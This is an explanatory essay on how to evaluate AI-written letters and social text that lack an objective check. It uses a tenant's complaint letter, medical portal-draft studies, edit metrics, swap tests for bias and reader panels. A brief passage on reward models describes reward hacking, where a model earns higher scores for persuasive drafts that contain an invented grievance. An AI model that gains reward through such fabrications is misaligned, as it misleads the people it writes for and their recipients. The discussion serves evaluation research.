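# Judging the quality of AI-written letters and other social text when no objective check exists

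## What a good letter is, and why it has no answer key

People increasingly ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write letters and messages for them. Some of this writing only passes on information, but much of it is *social text*, writing meant to affect a particular reader or relationship, such as a request, complaint, apology, reference or condolence.

Someone sending an AI-written letter has to decide whether to sign it, and a developer training a model on writing tasks has to decide thousands of times which outputs to reward. Neither can check a letter against an answer key, as they could with arithmetic, so people rely instead on fact checks, human readers, other language models acting as judges, marking schemes, forecasts of what will persuade, and experiments that measure what recipients do.

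### The tenant's two drafts

Suppose a tenant's boiler failed on 3 November. She pays 900 a month in rent and has emailed her landlord once about the fault. She wants a repair within 14 days and 150 off the rent, and she wants to stay on good terms. She asks a language model for a letter and gets two drafts.

Draft A is long and warm. It has a friendly opening, the history of the fault, both requests with reasons, and a closing line about sorting things out together. It also includes the false statement that two earlier letters went unanswered. She wrote no earlier letters, only the one email.

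Draft B is short, accurate and blunt. It includes the date of the failure, the date of her email, the 14 days and the 150, but the landlord couldn't tell from it that she cares about staying on good terms.

The false sentence in Draft A is easy to miss because it reads as smoothly as the rest and helps her case. The Straits Times column *How can we tell good AI from bad?* raises the same worry about business plans, where perhaps the worst result is one that is "persuasive and full of holes".

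### Three things "good" can mean

The first meaning is how readers rate the text. Suppose the tenant shows both drafts to ten friends. Draft A would probably do well, since it is friendly and complete and nothing on the page reveals that one claim is false. Some friends would still prefer B because they dislike padding. But a friend who prefers A isn't misjudging what is on the page.

The second meaning is what the letter causes the recipient to do, in this case how the landlord acts over the following weeks. Draft A might work better if goodwill gets a plumber to the flat sooner, but Draft B might if the landlord is busy and acts on whatever has a deadline in the second line. The false sentence adds a risk, because the landlord can search their inbox, find a single email, and turn an argument about a boiler into one about the tenant's honesty. A letter could also have mixed effects, such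 as getting the boiler fixed in a week but leaving the landlord unwilling to renew the lease.

The third meaning is what the letter truthfully shows about the sender. People read a letter for evidence of whether she keeps track of what happened, how angry she is, and how much trouble she took. Draft B is better on the events, since everything in it is true, but arguably worse on her attitude, because she wants to stay on good terms and B gives no sign of it. Draft A shows her goodwill but gets the history wrong. It is also doubtful how much A's warmth reveals about her, since a model will write just as warmly for a tenant who loathes her landlord. Warmth that took effort could work as a *costly signal*, which reveals a quality of the sender because it is harder to produce for people who lack that quality.

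Any of these rankings can disagree with the others, and the awkward case is when the false claim works. Two ignored letters are a stronger grievance than one email, so if the landlord never checks, Draft A may get the 150 faster than any honest letter would. Draft A would then be the better letter by the friends' ratings and by its effect, but she still shouldn't send it because the claim is false.

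How much each meaning matters depends on the kind of text. People write complaints mostly for their effect. A condolence letter makes no request, and it is valuable largely for what it shows about the sender's care. An employer reading a reference wants the referee's real opinion, so a reference that gets a weak candidate hired succeeds only from the candidate's point of view.

### Where a test settles the matter

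Unlike someone who asks a model for a letter, a programmer who asks for a function that sorts a list of dates can check the result with *unit tests*, short programs that run the function on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) groups code with simple sums, which a calculator can check, and mathematical proofs, which a proof assistant such as Lean (software that checks formal proofs step by step) can accept or reject. These checks are at least partly automated and can be repeated without limit, so a model can write, test and rewrite until the result passes.

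People who build benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models, choose tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) requires a checking program that is all but certain to catch errors and accept correct solutions. It excludes any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". It also offers a rough test of whether a task description is complete, in which two experts read the description and each writes a checker. The description is good enough if every solution that passes one checker would pass the other.

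The tenant's request fails that test. One housing adviser might require the letter to mention the landlord's legal duty to repair. Another might fail any draft that brings up the law this early, because it would strain relations with the landlord for no gain. No letter could satisfy both advisers, even though both understood the request correctly.

High benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model writes letters. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks, whereas people in real workplaces might not agree on whether a finished task was done well.

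Some parts of a letter do have an answer key. We can check that it subtracts 150 from 900 correctly and that it gives the right number of earlier messages. The other parts, such as tone, are harder to judge.

### Why a letter is hard to verify

A *hard-to-verify task* is one whose result nobody can easily and reliably mark right or wrong. The term covers several different problems, which need different remedies.

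Some tasks take a lot of work to verify, even though an answer exists and someone could find it. The tenant can check the claim about two earlier letters in a minute by opening her sent folder, but a developer who scores ten thousand such letters has no sent folders to open. Checking a job reference might take a phone call for every claim.

Other results are *delayed*. It can take the full 14 days to learn whether the landlord will meet a 14-day repair deadline, and it may take until the end of the lease to learn whether the tenant and landlord are still on good terms. By then the developer whose model wrote the letter has usually lost track of the letter.

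A *one-off* task can be tried only once. After the landlord has read Draft A, nobody can find out how the same landlord would have responded to Draft B alone. Even a quick repair is weak evidence that the letter worked, since the plumber may already have been booked. An experiment with hundreds of tenants could estimate which style works better on average, which is useful to a developer but of limited help to this tenant.

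The most direct test of the tenant's letter is to send it, which is risky because the letter is a one-off. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes this trade-off using drug testing. Giving a new drug to patients is very informative, but if the drug fails, the patient may already be dead. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not track what matters. For the tenant, sending the letter is like the drug trial, and reading it aloud to a friend is like the petri dish. The note also gives an example closer to letters, a company culture document, which is hard to judge as a text but which a firm could judge by its effect on something measurable, such as profit. That is right in principle, but profit moves for many reasons, and the effect of one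 document would be difficult to isolate.

Finally, a task can be *contested*, meaning that competent people with all the facts would still disagree. Even if everyone knew that B would bring in the full 150 and cool the relationship a little, and that A would do the reverse, someone would still have to decide which outcome is better. The tenant has the best claim to decide, but she may not know which she prefers until she sees the drafts, and a developer who trains one model for millions of senders can't ask them all.

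Different parts of the tenant's letter belong to each of the four kinds. Its factual claims are hard for anyone but her to check. Its effect is delayed and happens only once, and people can disagree about the tone and the balance between her aims.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives the contested part a mathematical form. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Y$ the output that the task calls for. The *reliability ceiling* of the task is

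$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone has seen the prompt, and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount of that uncertainty which the prompt removes. If the prompt fixes the answer, as in arithmetic, $R^* = 1$. Otherwise there is a gap, and Majumdar splits it in two:

$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u.$$

The term $\delta_r$ stands for missing information that someone could supply. The term $\delta_u$ stands for whatever depends on subjective factors with no fixed value. Tasks with neither gap are fully verifiable. Tasks with only the first are ideally verifiable, since more context would close the gap. Medical diagnosis is one of Majumdar's examples, because more tests can help. Tasks with a positive $\delta_u$ are unverifiable, and Majumdar lists creative writing, open-ended advice and culturally situated rhetoric among them. A letter of complaint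 seems to belong in this group.

The split is useful for the tenant. The number of earlier messages belongs to $\delta_r$, and she could have supplied it by pasting her one email into the prompt, but no pasted text would settle how blunt a letter should be.

The scheme fits letters less well in two ways. First, much of what looks subjective about a letter is determinate. This landlord will react to a blunt letter in a particular way, but nobody knows how before it arrives. Second, many different letters could serve the tenant equally well, so failing to match one target text is not a failure. Majumdar handles the same difficulty with code by counting all programs that pass the test suite as equivalent, but letters have no test suite to establish which versions are equivalent.

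### Fuzzy tasks

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute draw a related distinction. They place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, following the researcher Jan Leike. A *crisp task* has clear evaluation criteria. People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A *fuzzy task* lacks clear criteria for what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

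A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they would struggle to write down how. Bowkis and colleagues therefore single out *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, those "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". A developer could reduce random errors by averaging over more readers, but systematic errors all lean in the same direction, so adding readers only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

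They are concerned with AI systems that do safety research, and they mention writing only as a contrast. They class writing as an easy-to-supervise fuzzy task, one where humans can provide a reliable training signal. This is plausible for much of what makes prose good, since readers notice when a sentence is stilted or an apology sounds grudging. It is less plausible for the tenant's letter. Her ten friends would all miss the invented letters for the same reason, and they are guessing about a landlord they have never met. Their judgement is a decent guide to the first meaning of "good" but much less reliable for the other two.

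### Proxies and the terms for them

The temptation to use substitutes is strongest in training. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It breaks verifiability into five properties: everyone agrees what good solutions are, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree. "Proportional" is a loose description, but the list shows where letters fall short. Waiting for the landlord's reply is slow and yields one result per letter. A reader or a program can quickly score and rank many drafts, but the scores may not track quality.

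Such a score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality that people really want. *Validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often different judges reach the same verdict on the same text, for instance in a *pairwise comparison*, where each judge says which of two texts is better instead of scoring each one. Some agreement is luck, so researchers often report *kappa*,

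$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Two judges who each pick either draft half the time would agree on 50% of pairs by luck alone. If they agree on 70%, kappa is 0.4, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement is much easier to measure than validity, and people easily mistake one for the other. If all ten friends choose Draft A, they agree perfectly, but their choice doesn't show which letter is truthful.

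An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts, which takes less effort than asking the ten friends. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model uses to mark a text. One rubric in *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper that treats writing as a non-verifiable task, has bands of up to ten points for qualities such as following instructions, usefulness and relevance. A response that is generally on the right track but has factual errors is rated "useful but incomplete" and gets 6 to 8 points. Under this rubric, Draft A would lose a few points for its invented letters, and Draft B might lose as many for ignoring the instruction about good terms. Whoever wrote the bands decided in advance roughly how many points a false statement loses in any letter.

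A *reward model* learns from people's preferences to score texts, usually so that a developer can train another model on its scores. If the people who gave the preferences could not see the tenant's sent folder, the model being trained may well get higher scores for drafts like A. *Reward hacking* means raising a proxy score without improving the quality it stands for, and it can happen without anyone intending a lie.

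## Checking facts, instructions and edits

The tenant can check much of her letter without judging its style. She splits it into small parts and asks what would show each one to be wrong. She can check a factual statement, such as the date the boiler failed, against records or memory. Only she can vouch for a promise, because only she knows whether she means to keep it. A request has to match what she wants, including the amount and the deadline. She can check whether the letter follows her instructions by rereading her prompt.

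Sentences are convenient units to check, but they are often too large. "I sent you two letters and had no reply" makes three claims: the writer sent letters, there were two, and nobody answered. Some of these could be true and others false.

### Draft A, line by line

Suppose Draft A consists of these seven lines.

| Line in Draft A | Kind | What she checks it against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
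| I hope you are keeping well. | Courtesy | Nothing | Nothing to check |
| The boiler stopped working on 3 November. | Fact | Her memory and her email | True |
| I have since sent two letters about it and had no reply to either. | Facts | Her sent folder and inbox | False |
| As I have no heating, could you arrange a repair within 14 days? | Fact and request | Her flat and her own aims | True, and what she wants |
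| I would also ask for 150 off this month's rent of 900, which leaves 750. | Request and sum | Her own aims, the lease, arithmetic | Correct |
| I can be at home for the plumber on any weekday. | Promise | Her calendar | Only she can say |
| I am sure we can sort this out together. | Courtesy | Her instruction about good terms | Followed |

Her sent folder shows that the third line is wrong about both the number of messages and their form. Her inbox will show whether the landlord answered the email. She can easily fix the line by replacing it with the date of the email.

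Reading the letter line by line won't show her what is missing, so she also needs to list what she told the model and look for each item in the letter. She would then notice that Draft A never mentions her actual email, or that Draft B ignores her wish to stay on good terms. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, says omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to recognise that something is absent.

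Whether a draft follows its instructions can only partly be checked. Anyone can confirm that Draft A has a friendly closing line, but it is a matter of opinion whether one such line is enough to keep this landlord on her side.

### How often senders miss errors

The check helps only if the tenant spends the few minutes it takes. The best evidence on whether people do such checks comes from medicine. Many American health systems now use language models to draft replies to the messages that patients send through a *patient portal*, a secure website linked to their medical records. A clinician reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. Like letters, these replies have a named sender and a particular reader, who is often worried.

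Joshua Biro and colleagues tested this kind of checking in an experiment that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

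According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits, and at least 65% missed its error. In a group of 20, that is seven to nine people and at least 13 people, so at least four physicians edited each faulty draft but left its error in. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one of the 20 fixed all four drafts.

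Afterwards, 75% of the physicians nevertheless agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% agreed that they were trustworthy. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, people would read a more reliable model's drafts less carefully, and its rare errors would be more likely to reach the recipient.

This was a small simulation with four errors and no real patients, and the figures don't show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made writing unaided. Catching two of the errors also required a diagnosis, which is harder than the tenant's task of checking her sent folder. But unlike the doctors, she has a temptation to leave the error in, because the false line helps her case.

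### Programs that look for errors

A developer with thousands of letters to check could give a program access to some records. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built such a program at Stanford, which they describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. A language model decides whether a draft contains an error, then classifies any error using a list of 59 codes. They ran one version with the patient's message, the draft and some information from the medical record. A second version also had up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies, chosen to match the physician, department and specialty.

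Chen and colleagues then had a physician label 100 of the drafts and compared those labels with the program's. The physician found errors in 57 drafts, the basic program in 43, and the program with past replies in 36. They had filled about half the sample with drafts that the program had flagged, so the 57 doesn't reflect the normal error rate. The past replies made the program more accurate, even though it flagged fewer drafts. It assigned exactly the same codes as the physician in 50% of cases, up from 33%, counting drafts in which both found no errors as matches. With past replies, the program found 59 of the 102 errors that the physician marked, and it flagged 75 others that the physician did not.

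The physician marked faults of clinical reasoning in 54 drafts and faults of communication in 16, while the basic program marked 43 and 37. The program flagged communication too often and missed faults of reasoning. Some of the disagreement may come from the physician's own errors, since one person's labels served as the standard.

Past replies probably helped because many errors conflict with how a particular clinic works, such as sending a patient to the wrong service, and can't be detected from the draft alone. Similarly, neither a program nor a marking scheme with points for accuracy can catch the tenant's invented letters without her records.

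### Edits as a measure of quality

Hospitals store both the AI draft and the reply that the clinician sends, so researchers can compare the two without asking anyone for an opinion. The simplest measure is whether the clinician used the draft at all. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. They found that researchers in live trials typically count how often clinicians click "Start with Draft" instead of opening a blank reply. Average use in those trials was no higher than 20%.

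A later study in New York gave almost the same figure. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the prompts, so the measure seems to reflect the quality of the drafts.

Even an excellent draft is useless if no reply is necessary, and the system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response. The low rate therefore doesn't mean that four drafts in five were bad. Taste also matters. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that physicians leaned towards short, neutral drafts, while support staff were more receptive to warmer ones. Replies that began from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, against 355 for replies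 written from scratch, but the staff chose when to use a draft and may have chosen the easier messages.

Clicking "Start with Draft" also doesn't show how much of the draft the clinician keeps. One trial in the review by Hu and colleagues therefore measured the *Damerau–Levenshtein distance* between the draft and the final reply, which is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one into the other by inserting, deleting or replacing single characters or swapping two neighbouring ones. Clinicians in that trial used 17.5% of the drafts, but only 2.6% with minimal or no edits.

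A character count doesn't measure how important an edit is. If Draft A gave the landlord 41 days instead of 14, the tenant would correct it by swapping the two digits, an edit distance of 1. Deleting "I hope you are keeping well." has a distance of 28. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* raises the related objection that overall similarity scores for clinical notes do not show what content changed.

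Reading the edits can show how many of them fixed errors. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing an AI draft directly, and by telling the model what to change. The researchers sorted the edits into 63 deletions of redundant detail, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content and 9 rewordings, so corrections made up less than a fifth of the total. One of them fixed a serious error, in which the draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery. Many other edits cut padding or adapted the answer to local practice, for example by changing dollars to rupees.

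### Good, tolerable or unread

When the surgeons edited directly, they left 110 of the 144 drafts untouched. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left the draft's figure of one week because it was "not completely wrong". An edit log would record this draft as perfect, although the surgeon disagreed with its advice.

The surgeons seem to have read the drafts they left unchanged. They spent an average of 28 seconds on each draft and 50 on those they edited, which implies about 21 seconds on each unedited one. That is enough time to read some sixty words, about the length of a typical draft. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer was written, also rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. Leaving drafts unchanged had no obvious downside here, though no patients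 rated the answers.

An unedited draft may therefore be good, or the sender may have found it tolerable, skimmed it or never read it. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians sent some faulty drafts unedited, and these would have looked like successes in a log. If the tenant signs Draft A without changes, a developer who learns from edits will treat the draft as a success, including its invented letters.

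Researchers can separate these cases by planting known errors, as Biro and colleagues did, or by recording how long the draft was on the screen. They can also have someone write a reply without seeing any draft, then work out how much editing the draft would have needed.

### The Dartmouth metric

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) took this last approach at Dartmouth. They collected about 146,000 portal conversations from one American hospital system, each with a patient's message and a clinician's reply, and used about 144,000 of them for training. They tested on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. For two of these sets, paid clinicians wrote new replies.

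Their metric, *edit-F1*, treats the clinician's reply as the target. A program splits the reply into sentences. For each one, a language model trained for the purpose either picks out the matching content in the AI draft or reports that there is none. This gives three counts:

- expected matches ($EM$), content that the clinician could keep;
- expected additions ($EA$), content in the clinician's reply that the draft lacks;
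- expected deletions ($ED$), content in the draft that matches nothing in the reply.

Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. Edit-F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low:

$$P = \frac{EM}{EM+ED}, \qquad R = \frac{EM}{EM+EA}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,EM}{2\,EM+EA+ED}.$$

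Suppose the tenant, writing on her own, would have written five sentences, covering the date of the fault, her one email, the repair, the rent reduction and her hope of settling things amicably. Draft A has all of these except the email, so $EM = 4$ and $EA = 1$. She would delete three sentences, the greeting, the one about the two invented letters and the offer about the plumber, so $ED = 3$. Precision is 4/7, recall is 4/5, and edit-F1 is 8/12, or about 0.67.

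The greeting and the false claim count equally against the draft in this score because each takes one deletion to fix. The score measures how much editing the draft still needs, so a single sentence that could ruin the letter barely affects it.

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the expected reduction in editing, if additions and deletions count equally. In the example, she makes four changes to the draft, 67% fewer than the twelve it would take to delete all seven of its lines and write all five of her own. On a blank page she would have written just the five lines, so by that comparison the draft saves her only 20%.

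The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues report as a 25–26% reduction in edits. The top scorer was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt describing what good replies contain. Its recall was 0.43 and its precision was 0.20, so its drafts covered less than half of what the clinician wrote, and about four-fifths of each draft was surplus. For a ten-sentence reply, a clinician would have to delete roughly 17 sentences and write six. The draft saves time only if reading it and deleting the surplus takes less time than writing four sentences.

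Human clinicians also score low on this measure. Seegmiller and colleagues had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages, then treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. The average score was 0.24, so the best models came as close to a given clinician as a colleague did. Much of the expected editing must therefore reflect differences between competent people, and a low score alone can't show that a draft is bad. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a news item about the work's presentation at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July, emphasizes errors more than the metric justifies. The metric counts departures from one clinician's reply, whether or not they are mistakes. The edits are also estimates, and the tests didn't time any doctor editing a draft.

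Sorting sentences by purpose makes the comparison more informative. Seegmiller and colleagues worked with 13 doctors and nurses to define eight themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and medical assessment. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and offered a medical assessment in 34%. Small models without special guidance asked about symptoms in only 2% of replies but offered an assessment in 89%. They were answering when a clinician would often have asked a question first. A reader could easily miss this in a single draft, because an assessment looks helpful and nothing shows that a question is missing. The models had only about eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, so the percentages may not apply to those systems.

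### Changing one detail

A letter can pass all these checks and still be unfair. Suppose a professor asks a model to write references for Kelly and Joseph, two students with the same record. Kelly's reference describes her as warm and likeable, and Joseph's describes him as a natural leader. Both descriptions may be true of both students, so the professor has nothing to correct in either letter, and the problem shows only when someone compares the letters.

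In a *swap test*, the tester writes two prompts that differ in one detail, such as the name and pronouns of the person recommended, and compares the resulting letters. A model can write different letters even from the same prompt, so the tester needs many pairs to see whether the differences tend in one direction.

Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, set up such a test for applicants to train as orthopaedic surgeons. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts describing various relationships between mentor and applicant, changed only the gendered name and pronouns within each pair, and ran them through ChatGPT-5.0. A word-counting program then scored every letter on four summary measures and 28 categories of words. For each measure, they compared the male and female letters with a paired *t* test. This takes the difference $d$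 within each pair and asks whether the average difference is large compared with its random variation:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $s_d$ its standard deviation across pairs, and $n$ the number of pairs.

The pairing is valuable because each applicant serves as their own comparison. But even if the model treated men and women identically, one or two of the 32 measures would be expected to look biased if the tester counted any result with at most a 5% chance of arising by luck ($32 \times 0.05 = 1.6$). With only 30 pairs, the tester could also miss a small but real difference.

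The Kelly and Joseph example comes from *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), which tested Alpaca and an early ChatGPT. In one set-up the model received only a simple description of the candidate, and in the other it also received personal information and experience. The tests covered word choice, style and *hallucination*, meaning content the model made up. The paper reports significant gender biases in the letters. Both models are long out of date, so the result is a reason to test current models but doesn't show whether they have the same biases.

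A swap test adds most to a fact check when the letters contain hallucinations. A referee who checks each letter against the student's record would find individual invented details, but only a comparison between letters could show that the model tends to invent leadership for men and kindness for women.

A swap test also holds the candidate fixed, unlike studies of letters that people have written. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) cites earlier research that found persistent gender differences in the language used to evaluate applicants for medical fellowships. Some of that difference might reflect the candidates themselves, because the men and women in real letters are different people with different records.

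This test can't show which of two letters is better, or whether an employer would treat "warm" and "natural leader" differently. It also misses any fault that affects both letters equally, such as exaggerating every candidate's achievements. Names can suggest age, class and ethnicity as well as gender, so a careful tester uses several names for each group.

The same procedure works for facts. A developer could change only the number of earlier messages mentioned in the tenant's prompt, setting it to none, one and five. The line about those messages should change each time, while the date of the fault and the rent should stay the same. If every version mentions two unanswered letters, the model is adding a stock grievance regardless of what the tenant told it.

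## Asking people to rate or compare letters

After correcting the false line in Draft A, the tenant still has to choose between a warm letter and a blunt one. Her sent emails can't show her which is better, so she might ask other people. Developers do the same on a larger scale when they pay readers to judge a model's outputs. In both cases the answer depends on who the readers are, what they know and what they are asked to decide.

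### Setting up a panel

The tenant could ask friends, housing advisers or other landlords. Friends are easy to find, but they are on her side. Advisers have seen many such disputes. Other landlords are the most like the real recipient, though they still have to guess how her landlord would react.

The organiser of a panel normally hides who or what wrote each text, because some readers judge a text differently once they know a machine wrote it. The organiser also shuffles the order, in case readers favour the text they see first.

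Graders may be able to tell who wrote a letter even when the author's name is removed. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI test of how well models do professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from the file names but didn't change the style or content. They warn that graders may still have recognised some models, since OpenAI's often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An organiser could edit out such marks, but the panel would then be judging an altered text.

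Readers can score each text separately or compare two. In *WRAVAL*, Benedict, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked coworkers to score messages that a model had rewritten, for example to sound more professional. A score of 0 meant that the text was not a rewrite, 1 that the coworker couldn't use it, 2 that it needed minor changes, and 3 that it was ready to use. This scale is probably easier to apply than marks out of ten for "quality", because each score corresponds to a decision. But a language model had made up the original messages, so nobody needed to send them.

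Scores are hard to combine because some readers are generous and others strict. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, a study of short stories, put different readers' scores on a common scale with the formula

$$\rho = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}},$$

where $S$ is a reader's score for one text, and $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores that the same reader gave. Suppose one friend's scores run from 6 to 9 and another's from 2 to 8. An 8 from the first friend and a 6 from the second both become 0.67. The drawback is that a friend who thinks every letter is excellent and a friend who thinks every letter is dreadful both end up with scores from 0 to 1.

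Pairwise comparison, which asks readers which of two letters is better, avoids the problem that some readers score more strictly than others. But it doesn't show whether the better letter is fit to send.

### Putting numbers on agreement and preference

Suppose two readers each compare the same 100 pairs of letters, with a warm letter and a blunt one in every pair, and they choose the same letter in 70. If each reader picks the warm letter half the time, their kappa is 0.40, as in the earlier example. But if both pick the warm letter in 80% of pairs, they would agree by chance in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs, and their kappa is only 0.06. A raw agreement rate can therefore look respectable when two readers both tend to favor warm letters but agree on little else. For panels of three or more, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which applies a similar correction to the average agreement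 among all the readers of each text.

Kappa measures how consistent the readers are. To measure how strongly they prefer one letter to another, researchers often use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each letter a strength $\theta$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta_A - \theta_B = \ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)}.$$

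If 70 of 100 readers prefer Draft A to Draft B, the gap between them is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. If 60 of 100 readers prefer Draft B to the tenant's Draft C, that gap is $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. The two gaps add up to about 1.25, so we would expect 78 of 100 readers to prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. This lets a developer rank hundreds of drafts without paying for every possible comparison.

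The prediction assumes that all the letters lie on a single scale, which may be false if readers want different things. A might beat B on warmth, B might beat C on brevity, and C might still beat A because it mentions the landlord's legal duty. The gap of 0.85 could also arise in different ways. Every reader might have leaned slightly towards A, or 70 might have loved it while 30 couldn't stand it. The difference matters to the tenant because her landlord might dislike A as much as those 30 did.

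### What a larger panel can repair

Suppose the readers have to guess which of two letters would annoy the landlord less, and each reader is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that a majority of 11 readers is right is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.75.$$

With 101 readers it rises to about 98%. This is the case for large panels, and it works well against carelessness, tiredness and misreading.

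A majority vote fails when the readers share a bias, and adding readers makes it worse. If the bias leaves each reader right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

Real panels probably face a mixture. Suppose that in half the pairs everything relevant is on the page, and each reader is right 80% of the time. In the other half, the more attractive letter has a hidden fault, and each reader is right 40% of the time. The average reader is right in 60% of cases, as before. But a majority of 11 is now right in only 62%, because voting raises accuracy to about 99% in the first half and lowers it to about 25% in the second.

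The invented letters in the original Draft A are a hidden fault of this kind, so the tenant would do better to show her email to one friend than to ask a hundred people who haven't seen it.

### Trained writers and general readers

A panel's verdict can also depend on what sort of people are on it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how two groups of readers judged the same literary passages. Because the passages were literary, the results are only indirect evidence about letters.

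The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. They gave the same instructions to three models that are now well out of date: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The instructions included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content.

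Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage in random order, without being told which was which. In one task they chose the better-written passage. In another they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. They had to justify every choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write their reasons. Each pair was judged by 19 to 21 general readers and three of the trained writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers came from a pool of 516 college graduates.

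In a later round, the researchers replaced the prompted models with *fine-tuned* ones, which are models given extra training on a narrow set of texts. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage that the writers and models had to imitate.

| Readers | Question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Chose AI | Kappa | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Chose AI | Kappa |
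|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Trained writers | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI text. These ratios can make a preference look stronger than it is. If readers choose the AI text 70 times in 100, the odds of choosing it are 70/30 and the odds of choosing the human text are 30/70. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 5.4. Chakrabarty and colleagues report percentages for the fine-tuned models, but those for the prompted models have to be calculated from the odds ratios. Their "six- to eight-fold preferences for human excerpts" works out to trained writers choosing the human passage a little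 under three times in four.

With the prompted models, the trained writers clearly preferred the human passages for quality, while the general readers preferred the AI ones by a smaller margin. The general readers had no clear preference on style. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI text on both quality and style, although the trained writers' preference on quality was modest.

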